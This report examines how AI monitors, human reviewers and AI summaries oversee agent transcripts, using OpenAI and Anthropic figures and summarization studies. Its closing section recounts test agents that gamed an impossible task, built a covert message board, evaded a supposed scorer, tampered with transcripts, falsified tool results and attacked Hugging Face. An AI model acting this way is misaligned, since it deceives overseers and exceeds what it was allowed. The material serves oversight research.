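Better recall would barely help the person who reads 50 flags. If the AI reader found all 100 bad transcripts, the expected number would rise only from 0.45 to 0.50. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01 percent, would raise it to about 4. As a rough formula for rare problems, when most flags are false:

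precision ≈ recall × share of records that are bad ÷ false-positive rate

For about half the flags to be real, the AI reader's false-positive rate has to be about as low as the rate of bad transcripts, which here is one in 100,000. As agents improve and bad transcripts become rarer, a larger share of the same reader's flags will be false alarms.

Any of these rates can vary for the same monitor, for example with the length of the session. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested seven models on synthetic agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, giving each model two versions of a session and a rule for comparing them. Two models were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, with drops of up to 39 percentage points. The other five did about as well on long sessions or improved. The two models' scores on short sessions did not predict their failure on long ones.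 All seven were older models, and current ones may handle long sessions better, but a company would still have to test its monitor on sessions as long as those it will read.

### Ranking the flags

A reviewer with 10,090 flags and time to read 50 would usually have a second AI reader sort the flags, then start at the top. Suppose the second reader gives its highest mark to half of the 90 real flags and to one in 200 of the 10,000 false ones. The top group then contains 45 real flags and 50 false ones. If the reviewer reads 50 of these 95, they can expect to see about 24 bad transcripts, compared with 0.45 if they chose 50 at random from all 10,090.

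The gain depends on whether the second reader can distinguish records that the first could not, perhaps by spending more effort on each record or seeing more of the context. If the second reader is the same model with the same information, it may also put the harmless transcripts it wrongly flagged the first time at the top of the list.

Severity also differs from certainty. Suppose the AI reader rates the invoice problem as almost certain and gives a one-in-fifty chance that another agent was preparing to delete a customer database. A company would rightly want someone to check the database case first, because EUR 1,840 is a small loss. But ranking by severity also puts many unlikely disasters ahead of small problems that are almost certainly real. If agents wrongly pay a thousand small invoices, all thousand flags will be near the bottom of the list. A person would notice the pattern from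 a count of similar flags, but probably never from reading the top 50.

Even in this favorable example, people see only 24 of the 100 bad transcripts. The AI reader missed 10, the ranking placed 45 too far down the list, and people ran out of time before reaching another 21. If people overlook 30 percent of the bad transcripts they read, they recognize about 17. If the monitors had covered only half the traffic, people would recognize about 8. The final number depends on the success rates of all these steps multiplied together, so a company may gain less from improving the AI reader's recall from 90 to 99 percent than from giving people time to read another 45 transcripts.

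People who read only the top-ranked flags also learn nothing about the rest. If staff used ten of their 50 weekly reviews for flags picked at random, they would find fewer bad transcripts that week. But over a year they would read 520 such flags, enough to estimate how many real problems the ranking puts near the bottom. Transcripts that no monitor flagged would need a separate test.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

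In March 2026 OpenAI described how it uses AI to monitor its internal coding agents. The system had reviewed tens of millions of transcripts over five months, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to two of the company's safety and security teams. Many came from tests in which staff deliberately provoked bad behavior. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, where a model pursues a hidden plan.

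From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues put the alerts at between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of transcripts. The range is wide because "tens of millions" is vague. One thousand alerts are 0.01 percent of 10 million transcripts and 0.001 percent of 100 million. Over five months, 1,000 alerts average about 46 a week.

According to Anthropic figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's offline system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review in August 2026, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases went to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one to two transcripts in every thousand. Anthropic hasn't published the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues use the number flagged each week and the flag rate to estimate it at 50 to 100 million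 a week.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that AI monitored | Tens of millions in five months | 50 to 100 million a week (derived) |
| Transcripts sent to people | About 1,000 in five months | About 50 a week |
| Share sent to people | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.00005% to 0.0001% |

The paper's executive summary gives a figure of less than 0.01 percent, which is true of both companies, but that limit is about a hundred times the paper's estimate for Anthropic. The Anthropic estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform. It also uses the transcripts that the monitor read as the total, so if the monitor read only a sample of the traffic, agents wrote more than this and people read an even smaller share.

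The two percentages are hard to compare because the companies may define a transcript differently. The 30,000 agents at work on Anthropic's platform at any one time add up to about 300 million minutes of work a week, or three to six minutes for each of the 50 to 100 million transcripts. The company also counted a little over a billion agent decisions in August, or two to five per transcript. Either most of these agents finish within minutes, or each transcript covers only a short piece of a longer run. In the second case, someone who reads 50 transcripts has seen a few hours of agent work in fragments. A monitor may read short records more reliably, but a problem that develops over a whole day could look harmless in each fragment.

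Reading a tiny share of transcripts can be adequate oversight if they are ranked well. Fifty a week could be enough with a perfect ranking, but even 50,000 might not be with a poor one. In the Anthropic figures, the first monitor's flag rate is close to the one in the example above, but people read only one flag in 2,000. Automated review filters out the other 99.95 percent, so this second stage almost entirely determines whether a problem the first monitor catches reaches a person. It also supplies AI-written summaries with the flags.

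Human review, the last step in this process, has also had little testing. Outside researchers have tried to get bad behavior past the companies' monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summarizing and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both monitors and reviewers. US airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray displays.

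### How quickly a person sees a flag

Even when a monitor flags the right record quickly, people may not act on it in time. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Anthropic reports that its human reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, which is soon enough to learn about agents' habits but very slow for stopping an agent that is causing damage.

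Anthropic has an online monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Mint reports that the monitor covers every action on the platform and that in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. It can block an action without a person reading anything. But a blocked agent can try another route, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that agents do this at machine speed while people are still reading.

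The queue can also back up. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reading 50 a week, clearing them would take nearly two years. Reviewers would surely work faster in an emergency, as the paper acknowledges, but it is unclear whether they could work fast enough. The paper suggests that governments could treat a lengthening queue as a warning sign.

### What the counts leave out

The companies argue that AI monitoring finds more than people find without it. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels, as well as incidents they had not reported. This supports the companies' argument because the employees' reports came from outside the monitoring system. Relying on such reports is also the realistic alternative to AI monitoring, and an employee sees only a few agents' work, mostly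 in passing, while the monitor goes through tens of millions of transcripts.

Catching every incident that employees report is stronger evidence of a monitor's recall when there are more reports. If employees had reported 30 incidents and the monitor had caught them all, the rule of three would put its miss rate for such incidents below about 10 percent. If they had reported only three, the miss rate could be as high as 63 percent. These bounds apply only to problems that employees notice, which are probably more conspicuous than average and so probably easier for the monitor to catch.

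The absence of any alerts at the highest level is harder to interpret. If the monitor never missed such a case, zero alerts in 10 million transcripts would put the rate below about three in 10 million. If it catches only an unknown fraction r of cases (its recall), the upper bound for n transcripts becomes 3/(nr). At 1 percent recall, the bound rises to about three in 100,000, and at zero recall there is no bound. A scheming agent would be trying to avoid detection, so recall measured on ordinary mistakes may be a poor guide to how often the monitor catches scheming.

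Missed events generally don't appear in any of these counts. A company whose monitor misses half of all incidents publishes the same kind of table as one whose monitor catches them all, but with smaller numbers.

Anthropic found one such gap. Before disclosing three incidents in which its models broke into real companies' systems, the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought the models could have reached the internet. To save time, it relied on an AI agent's search. Anthropic later explained that the search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while preparing files to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

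## How AI condenses long records and what is lost

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three outside investigators had six days at OpenAI to study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. If all three had read for eight hours a day, together they would have finished less than one transcript of 3 million tokens. Anyone with so little time needs a shorter version of the record, and an AI usually writes it. People tend to read this summary instead of the transcript, whereas a flag points them to a transcript they can open.

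### Summaries of summaries

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Hierarchical summarization gets around the limit in three steps:

1. Software splits the record into parts that fit in the window.
2. A model summarizes each part without seeing the others.
3. A model summarizes groups of those summaries, and repeats this until one summary remains.

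Researchers at OpenAI developed the method in 2021 to summarize books and trained a model specifically for it. Later researchers skipped this training and gave a general-purpose model instructions at each step, as Ou and Lapata (2025) explain in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*.

Anthropic adopted the method in October 2024, when it launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company was worried about harm that is visible only across many interactions. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores one interaction at a time can't tell these apart. It is also designed mainly to detect the kinds of harm its developers thought of.

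*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two layers. In the lower layer, a model reads a single interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and condenses it to a few hundred tokens. Its instructions specify a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic withholds the exact wording to make the summarizer harder to attack. In the upper layer, the model receives hundreds of these summaries at once, typically all from one user, and writes a report on that user's activity. The report is meant to break down the kinds of use, analyze possible harm, and cite representative interactions.

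Summaries alone don't show which reports people should review, so Anthropic combined summarization with classification. The instructions define tiers of harm, with examples of each, and staff decide what to review based on the tier the model assigns. Anthropic also tells the model to flag plainly harmful activity that the definitions don't cover. This worked at least once, when the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, an activity nobody had listed.

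An invented user shows how much the two layers save. Suppose the user has 200 interactions of 50,000 tokens each:

| Text | Tokens | Time for a person to read |
|---|---|---|
| Original interactions | 10 million | 525 hours |
| 200 interaction summaries of 300 tokens | 60,000 | 3 hours |
| One report on the user | 600 | 2 minutes |

Anthropic's staff checked the lower layer by comparing summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether the use was harmful, and 98 percent complete enough, counting those with minor faults. At that rate, a report built on 200 summaries would include about eight that were not accurate enough. Those eight would be unlikely to hide a click farm, but they could matter a great deal if only one interaction was harmful.

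Sumers and colleagues say the quality of the upper layer is harder to measure because its reports contain broader inferences. Reviewers read each report first and, if they agreed that it pointed to a violation, checked the cited interactions and a random sample of others. They found the reports highly reliable. But this procedure is better at catching false alarms than missed violations, because reviewers had no reason to open the originals when a report wrongly made a user look harmless. Anthropic presented the system as early research, and it looked for misuse by customers, which may be easier to recognize than an agent's own mistakes.

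### How much survives each layer

If a detail survives each layer of summarizing with probability q, its chance of surviving k layers is q^k.

| Chance of surviving one layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% |

The number of layers needed depends on how much each one shortens the text. If each layer shortens it a hundredfold, three layers reduce the 3.9 billion tokens in the earlier example to 3,900, which take twelve minutes to read. With a tenfold reduction per layer, it takes six. Using fewer layers gives a detail fewer chances to be dropped, but each layer has to cut more, so changing the number of layers may not help much. If a summarizer kept sentences at random, a detail would have a one-in-a-million chance of surviving with either design. A q of 90 percent therefore assumes that the model is very good at recognizing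 what matters.

Which details the model recognizes as important depends on its instructions. If they call for every payment and the reason for it, the model looks for reasons at each layer and has a place to put them. A detail that nobody anticipated is kept only if it looks important, often to a model that has seen only part of the record. In the invoice case, the supplier's page and the payment might fall into different parts, and neither looks alarming alone. As the table illustrates, a requested detail with a 99 percent chance of surviving each layer will nearly always survive all four layers, while an unrequested one with a 70 percent chance will usually be lost.

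Repetition also makes a detail more likely to survive summarization. If ten interactions contain the same suspicious detail and each summary has a 50% chance of keeping it, at least one summary will almost certainly include it. A detail that occurs only once has a 50% chance of being kept. Hierarchical summaries should therefore be much better for finding habits than single events.

The formula assumes that q is the same at every layer and that a detail's survival at one layer is independent of its survival at the next. Neither is quite true, because some details are more likely to survive than others. Suppose half of all details always survive and the other half have an 80 percent chance of surviving each layer. On average, 90 percent survive the first layer. After 20 layers, 51 percent remain, whereas q^k with a q of 90 percent predicts 12 percent.

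In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave an AI model a 195-word news article about library renovations and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, then repeated this through chains of 100 relays. Of the 26 details they tracked, 8.8 survived on average. Most of the losses came in the first 20 relays, and then the count settled at around nine. If each relay had kept about 98.9 percent of the details, the result after 100 relays would have been the same, but 21 details would have remained after 20.

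The details that lasted were those central to the story, such as people, places and the main sum of money. Survey percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared early. When the researchers had the model rewrite the final version for a human reader, it recovered almost none of the lost details. People who read the relayed text found it more credible than the original but recalled the facts less well.

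A relay chain is only a rough model of hierarchical summarization. Each relay passed on one short article, whereas a summarizer has to fit many parts into the space of one, so even details that survive a relay may be dropped. But a real summarizer wouldn't use 100 layers. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly tested repeated translation, reports that designers can reduce the distortion, though not eliminate it, by making the model's output less random and its instructions tighter.

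### Four kinds of fault

A summary can also go wrong by adding things. Suppose the invoice agent made 41 payments that afternoon, 40 of them with a matching purchase order. A one-line summary could mislead Dana in four different ways:

| Fault | A summary might read | The trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent paid 41 invoices. | One had no purchase order. |
| Invention | Dana approved invoice 4471. | The record contains no such approval. |
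| Overstatement | The agent matches invoices to orders before paying. | It did so 40 times out of 41. |
| Adopting the text's point of view | The agent met the supplier's requirement to settle first. | The requirement was an outsider's planted instruction. |

Omission is usually the most common error in AI summaries. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on 1,800 conversations. GPT-5's summaries left out 18.3 percent of the key facts, while only 3.6 percent of their statements were unsupported by the conversations. Omission was worse in longer conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out 20 percent of the key facts from medical conversations, which averaged about 1,100 tokens, and 38 percent from meetings, which averaged about 10,000.

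These results look much worse than the 98 percent that Anthropic's staff judged complete enough, but the two tests used different standards. Zhou and colleagues told the models only to summarize the conversation, then counted individual facts. Another AI model had picked out those facts, and people settled the doubtful ones. Anthropic gave its summarizer a specific purpose and had people rate whole summaries against it. Models newer than the ones Zhou and colleagues tested probably omit less, but a 10,000-token meeting is very short compared with the records agents produce.

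Models that reason before they answer kept more of the key facts than comparable models that don't. But they were no more faithful to the conversation, and some were less faithful. Better reasoning might therefore keep models from leaving out key facts without keeping them from making things up.

Results on agents' own memories also suggest that condensing omits important things. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) presents a method for condensing the memory an agent carries from one stretch of work to the next. A small AI model judged that 8.08 percent of the updates made with this method omitted something important, 0.14 percent distorted something and 0.01 percent made something up. The paper rightly warns against comparing these rates, because condensing means leaving things out, whereas the model has to actively write a falsehood.

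Invented details can still be the main problem in some fields. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 AI summaries of clinical trials for six kinds of fault, on a scale where 1 is a clear violation and 3 is fully faithful. Unsupported claims scored worst, with an average of 1.55, though the sample is small and the scores are one person's judgment. In *LLM4Log*, a review of 145 papers on AI analysis of software logs, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) warn that invented details can mislead people responding to an incident.

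Summarizing in layers makes invented statements harder to correct. Once a false sentence enters a lower summary, the model writing the next layer normally has only the lower summaries to work from, so it treats the sentence as part of the record. Ou and Lapata tried giving the model selected passages from the original along with the summaries. They tested Llama 3.1 models on court documents and books of more than 100,000 tokens, and the added passages generally improved faithfulness scores. However, the passages take up space in the model's input, and a person or program still has to select them.

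Overstatement is harder to spot because each word may have some basis in the text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they condensed. They looked for three changes:

- A statement about a measured group became one about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
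- A result in the past tense moved into the present tense.
- A finding became a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them, 65 of its summaries did, and when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Across the models they tested with different instructions, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, and it is unclear why. For full articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by medical experts, which didn't differ reliably from the articles.

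Three of the newer models overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases, while Claude models did so in at most 20 percent and sometimes not at all. Setting the randomness of the output to zero cut the odds of overgeneralizing by 76 percent. All ten models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broad conclusions were true, only whether they appeared in the original text. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests that models may simply treat unqualified statements as more credible than people do.

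For someone overseeing agents, a summary becomes dangerous when it replaces a count with a general statement about what the agent does. If Dana reads "The agent matches invoices to orders," she will believe it of every payment, including the one that matters. Repeated summarizing can also flatten a record's tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that confident and tentative texts both drifted toward moderate confidence, and emotional texts toward calm. An urgent warning in a transcript might therefore read like a routine remark in the top-level summary.

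The evidence on whether AI models adopt a text's point of view comes mostly from medicine, where researchers use "spin" for wording that makes a treatment look better than the trial's results warrant. According to *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), spin in an abstract swayed AI models more than it swayed human experts. It also carried over into the plain-language versions that models wrote, although this finding relies on the judgments of other models, which varied in how strongly they reacted. Agent transcripts could be a harder case because the agent under review wrote much of the text, including the account of why each step was reasonable, and outsiders may have written some of the rest.

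### When an agent summarizes for itself

Agents also read summaries. An agent on a long task eventually fills its context window. Products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex then have it write a handoff summary, drop most of the history and continue from the summary. Often no person reads this summary. The agent that continues the work, called the successor here, treats it as its own notes.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied what such notes say about permission. The tasks were synthetic office and coding jobs, each with a list of which actions the agent could take, which it could not, and which needed someone's approval. Chu then looked for summaries that contradicted the list. On tasks that played no part in developing the test, two small models produced these results:

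| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1,044 | 1,094 |
| With an unsupported restriction | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| With an unsupported permission | 0.1% | 1.3% |

A case counted only if two AI readers agreed on it, and they read only summaries that fixed rules had flagged, so the rates are minimums if the AI readers were right. Two people who checked samples found more cases than the AI readers did.

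An agent may write many handoff summaries in one task, so even a 1.3 percent error rate matters. If it writes 20 summaries and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false permission is 23 percent.

To test whether the false sentences changed anything, Chu reran the successor from the moment of the handoff with neutral filler in their place. In other runs, the successor received the full history instead of a summary.

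| What the successor did | Original summary | False sentence replaced | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation after a false restriction, development tasks | 98% | 59% | 70% |
| The same, new tasks, main planned test | 85% | 80% | 34% |
| The same, new tasks, follow-up | 78% | 68% | 35% |
| Acted without permission after a false permission, two sets combined | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| The same, later set | 35% | 23% | 8% |

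The evidence on restrictions is weak. The large effect on the development tasks mostly disappeared in the main planned test (p = 0.58), and the follow-up result (p = 0.027) depends heavily on a few tasks and one of the models. On the new tasks, the problem often began when an agent asked to act on the wrong target and the system refused. The summary then recorded the refusal as a general need for approval. Removing that sentence still left the successor without the right target, so it kept asking. When Chu wrote the true permission into the summary, including the target, most of the requests stopped. The missing target therefore seems to have caused more of the requests than the invented rule did.

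False permissions are rarer and more worrying. In one case, a man named Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary kept the approval but left out the withdrawal, and the successor renamed the folder in two of four runs. It did so in none of the four runs where filler replaced the sentence about the approval. Chu combined the two sets after seeing the results, and all the improvement came from one model, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two larger models also wrote false permissions, in 0.2 and 0.9 percent of summaries, but their successors never acted on them. Nearly all of these permissions came from one task, on which successors seldom acted anyway.

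A false permission also makes the later record harder to read correctly. The successor would sincerely write that Mehta had approved the change. An AI reader that saw only the later part of the transcript would find a clear reason and an authorized action, because the withdrawal would be in a part it had condensed separately.

Most of the invented restrictions on the development tasks seem to have started as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases, the agent had already linked the action to approval in its earlier reasoning, often in words like "I might need approval". The summary then left out the "might". Chu suspected that the cause was the general instructions, which included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with one that limited the need to cases named in the rules or the user's request cut unsupported restrictions from 1.8 to 0.3 percent of summaries on new tasks. Agents still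 asked for the approvals they did need about as often as before. The fix is easy to make, but it works only where someone has written down every requirement.

The models were small, and commercial agents may behave differently, but OpenAI has reported related problems in its own training runs. According to Chu, the company flagged summaries containing instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15 percent of one model's handoffs and 0.27 percent of another's, and later reduced the rate by improving how it graded the models. Omissions can be just as harmful. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), also cited by Chu, found that agents took prohibited actions after a summary dropped the rule against them.

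### Ledgers that later questions can reuse

A summary covers the questions its author had in mind. Companies often think of new questions later, after an incident or a rule change, and must then reread the records or rely on a summary written for another purpose. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in *Write Once, Check Many*. A writer model reads each transcript once and produces a ledger, a factual account of what the agent did and what resulted, with no verdict. A reader model can later check the ledger against any new rule without opening the transcript.

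The researchers compared two forms of ledger. A structured ledger has seven fixed sections, including the actions in order, the user's explicit limits, and a comparison between the names and numbers the agent used and those that came up earlier. A narrative ledger describes every action in ordinary prose, with its recipient, amount and outcome. Its target length is about 1,100 tokens. The writer never saw the rules, so it couldn't tailor the ledger to them.

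Each score below is the chance that the reader is more suspicious of a randomly chosen transcript with a rule violation than of a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would score 0.5. The same 12-billion-parameter model did all the reading, and the transcripts come from tests in which some agents pursued a hidden task.

| What the reader checked | Narrative ledger | Structured ledger | Full transcript |
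|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against a single action | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.881 |
| The same rules without the names of tools | 0.891 | 0.862 | 0.836 |
| Rules that combine several facts | 0.777 | 0.705 | 0.706 |
| Sabotage by agents that operate a computer | 0.770 | 0.743 | 0.896 |

In the first three rows, the narrative ledger did at least as well as the full transcript, which suggests that a shorter record can help a weak reader by removing distractions. A larger model that reread the transcripts scored higher than the ledger on single actions (0.923) but lower on combined facts (0.713). An ordinary concise summary scored 0.743 on single actions. Its shorter length explains part of this disadvantage, since the narrative ledger fell to 0.818 when the researchers capped it at 1,600 tokens.

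Prose ledgers preserved details better than the untrained writer's ledgers with fixed sections. Across 611 actions with a recipient, amount or file, the narrative ledgers kept that detail next to the action 71 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the untrained structured ledgers. The untrained writer tended to group actions in the structured version, and in one case it reduced ten purchases to a single line and lost the amount needed to apply a spending rule.

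The savings depend on how many questions come later. Writing a ledger for one of these transcripts costs about 32,000 tokens, and each check then costs about 2,100. Rereading costs about 30,000 every time. For n separate checks, the totals are:

ledger: 32,000 + 2,100n

rereading: 30,000n

Checking with a ledger uses slightly more tokens than checking without one for the first check, but fewer from the second onward. Eight checks take about 49,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without. If a company knows all its rules in advance, it can check them in a single reading, and most of the advantage disappears.

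In the invoice case, a good ledger would record that the agent paid EUR 1,840 and found no purchase order. If the company later banned payments without an order, the reader could find this one. If the company wanted to know which suppliers' pages had contained planted instructions, the ledger might be useless, because its writer had no reason to copy the page. Nagarajan and colleagues found the same weakness in tests. Ledgers did worse than full transcripts when the evidence was in long files, command output or the text of messages. Some also failed to record whether the user or the agent had taken an action. The researchers recommend keeping the originals, because later checks that rely on the ledger will miss any fact it omits. They didn't test agents that try to keep things out of the ledger.

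Ledgers do less to help people read the records themselves. The typical transcript from these tests had about 28,000 tokens, so a narrative ledger shortens it roughly 25-fold. At the same ratio, one person would need about four years to read the ledgers for 1,300 transcripts of 3 million tokens each, compared with a hundred years for the full transcripts.

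## The Hugging Face investigation, in which AI read the records for the investigators

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On July 8, according to METR, one of them began leaving messages for the others in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the calculated flags because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify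 them, although OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents spent days on joint projects to get around the supposed scorer, and on July 11 about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how it worked. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

Anyone reading the agents' chains of thought at the time would probably have noticed the message board, because agents that found it often wrote lines like "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." OpenAI had learned of related trouble a few days earlier through an outage. Agents were already exchanging messages through the package store in late June, and on July 4 their heavy traffic disrupted it. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on July 6, which erased the old messages, and allowed tests to resume the next day. Hundreds of agents then attacked another company. Explaining why was a much bigger job than noticing the attack,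 and OpenAI let three outsiders try.

### What there was to read

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13 and excluded how the behavior had arisen in training and how well its safeguards had worked.

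About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, so the investigators couldn't question it or run it again. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but otherwise had to work from two sets of records. One contained about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the agents' chains of thought. The other was a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Each entry could hold only a short text, so agents had cut each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

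This is the message that started the board:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

Most of the message is in English, but it's hard to understand from the words alone. The letters "zz" put it at the top of the list that other agents saw. "PHASEONE" and the number identify the task. "No consumer" means that no other part of the program uses the output of the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit. The program discards that output, so the flaw can't reveal the flag. The agent was asking for ideas about an impossible task. Other agents often seemed to understand messages this short at once, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

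The investigators had a harder time understanding the message. They kept seeing the word "PHASEONE" in later messages and took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was a name, usually for a second agent with the same task, which had taken over the first agent's research and then organized much of the work on the board. The message is readable in principle, but the context needed to understand it was in other messages and in the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

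The agent's reasoning was also sometimes hard to understand. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty passages of it word for word, so they paraphrased others. They used special brackets wherever they were unsure what the agent had meant.

### How AI did the reading

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and these agents often managed sub-agents that had sub-agents of their own. For a question such as whether any agent had tried to warn a person, the work went through these steps:

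1. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript, one context window at a time, and listed the entries that showed the behavior. It explained each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5. The investigators call this a classifier sweep.
2. An analysis agent read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It searched some of the transcripts further, and sometimes had a sub-agent read a whole one and answer questions about it.
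3. The analysis agent wrote up its conclusions and the most noteworthy examples.
4. The investigators read the write-ups and looked at selected passages themselves.

They also read many board messages directly, along with some passages that they had picked at random or that OpenAI's researchers had pointed out.

GPT-5.6 Sol could not do this as OpenAI normally supplies it, because the filters that stop people from using it for hacking also interfered with analyzing records of hacking. OpenAI had to turn them off. It also raised the limit on how much text the investigators could process, from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. At the higher rate, and at the 3 million tokens per transcript assumed earlier, one pass through all the transcripts takes about ten minutes, compared with a hundred working years for a person. OpenAI gave the investigators free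 API credits to use the model. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript, for an analysis that covered each one many times.

They ran twelve sweeps on the full set:

| What the sweep looked for | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 agents |
| Communicating away from the main board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages | Some attempts, none successful, and another channel that the sweep for channels had missed |
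| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | No major target besides OpenAI, on a quick reading |
| Large joint projects | Mostly unread |
| Team structures | Mostly unread |
| Helping other agents for no clear benefit | Many examples |
| Deceiving people | Some examples, such as harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious code |
| Evading security checks | Mostly unread |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts |
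| Manipulating the chain of thought to fool the scorer | No evidence |
| Alerting people | Three to six agents considered it, and none did it |

The three sweeps marked "mostly unread" ran like the others, but the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of their output. For the sweep on security checks, they used examples from an earlier run over fewer transcripts instead. The agents' analysis was shorter than the transcripts, but it still came to well over a thousand pages in total. At 500 words a page, one person would need about 35 hours, or more than four working days, to read a thousand pages.

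The write-ups were also often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. That matters more than their length, because a reader with limited time can stop early if the main points come first. The investigators couldn't count on the write-ups being organized that way.

Some jobs suited AI well, such as helping to work out when each action happened. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for single actions, and the investigators needed to know which agent did something first to explain what happened. They had AI agents search for clock readings that agents had happened to see, and estimated the times in between. When they hid one known time and estimated it from its neighbors, the typical error was 12 seconds across about 139,000 trials. Stretches with many clock readings were overrepresented in these trials, and the worst estimate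 was about nine hours off. But OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

A random sample was enough to detect something that happened often. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the organizer whose name the investigators had misread. With so few agents sampled, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent, but even 15 percent would mean that this one agent influenced many others.

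### What the AI readers got wrong

Two of the mistakes went unnoticed for some time. An analysis agent preparing a draft figure left out a large amount of data. Another compared two sets of transcripts and reported differences it had made up. Both outputs looked like finished work. A reader can't tell from a chart that half the data is missing, and has to go back to the transcripts to check whether two sets really differ.

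The sweeps also missed things. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. An early sweep for deception did not pick up the falsification. The investigators came across it in follow-up work on their last visit and then wrote a sweep specifically for it, but that sweep still missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the board.

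False alarms were easier to deal with. The sweep for agents that thought of alerting people returned ten hits, of which three to six were real, and a person can check all ten.

Some of the counts depended heavily on what the investigators asked for. One classifier, which seems to have applied its instructions narrowly, found that at least 20 percent of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates used looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, and came to about 50 percent. Neither number is wrong, but someone who saw only one would get a different idea of how common the interest was than someone who saw only the other.

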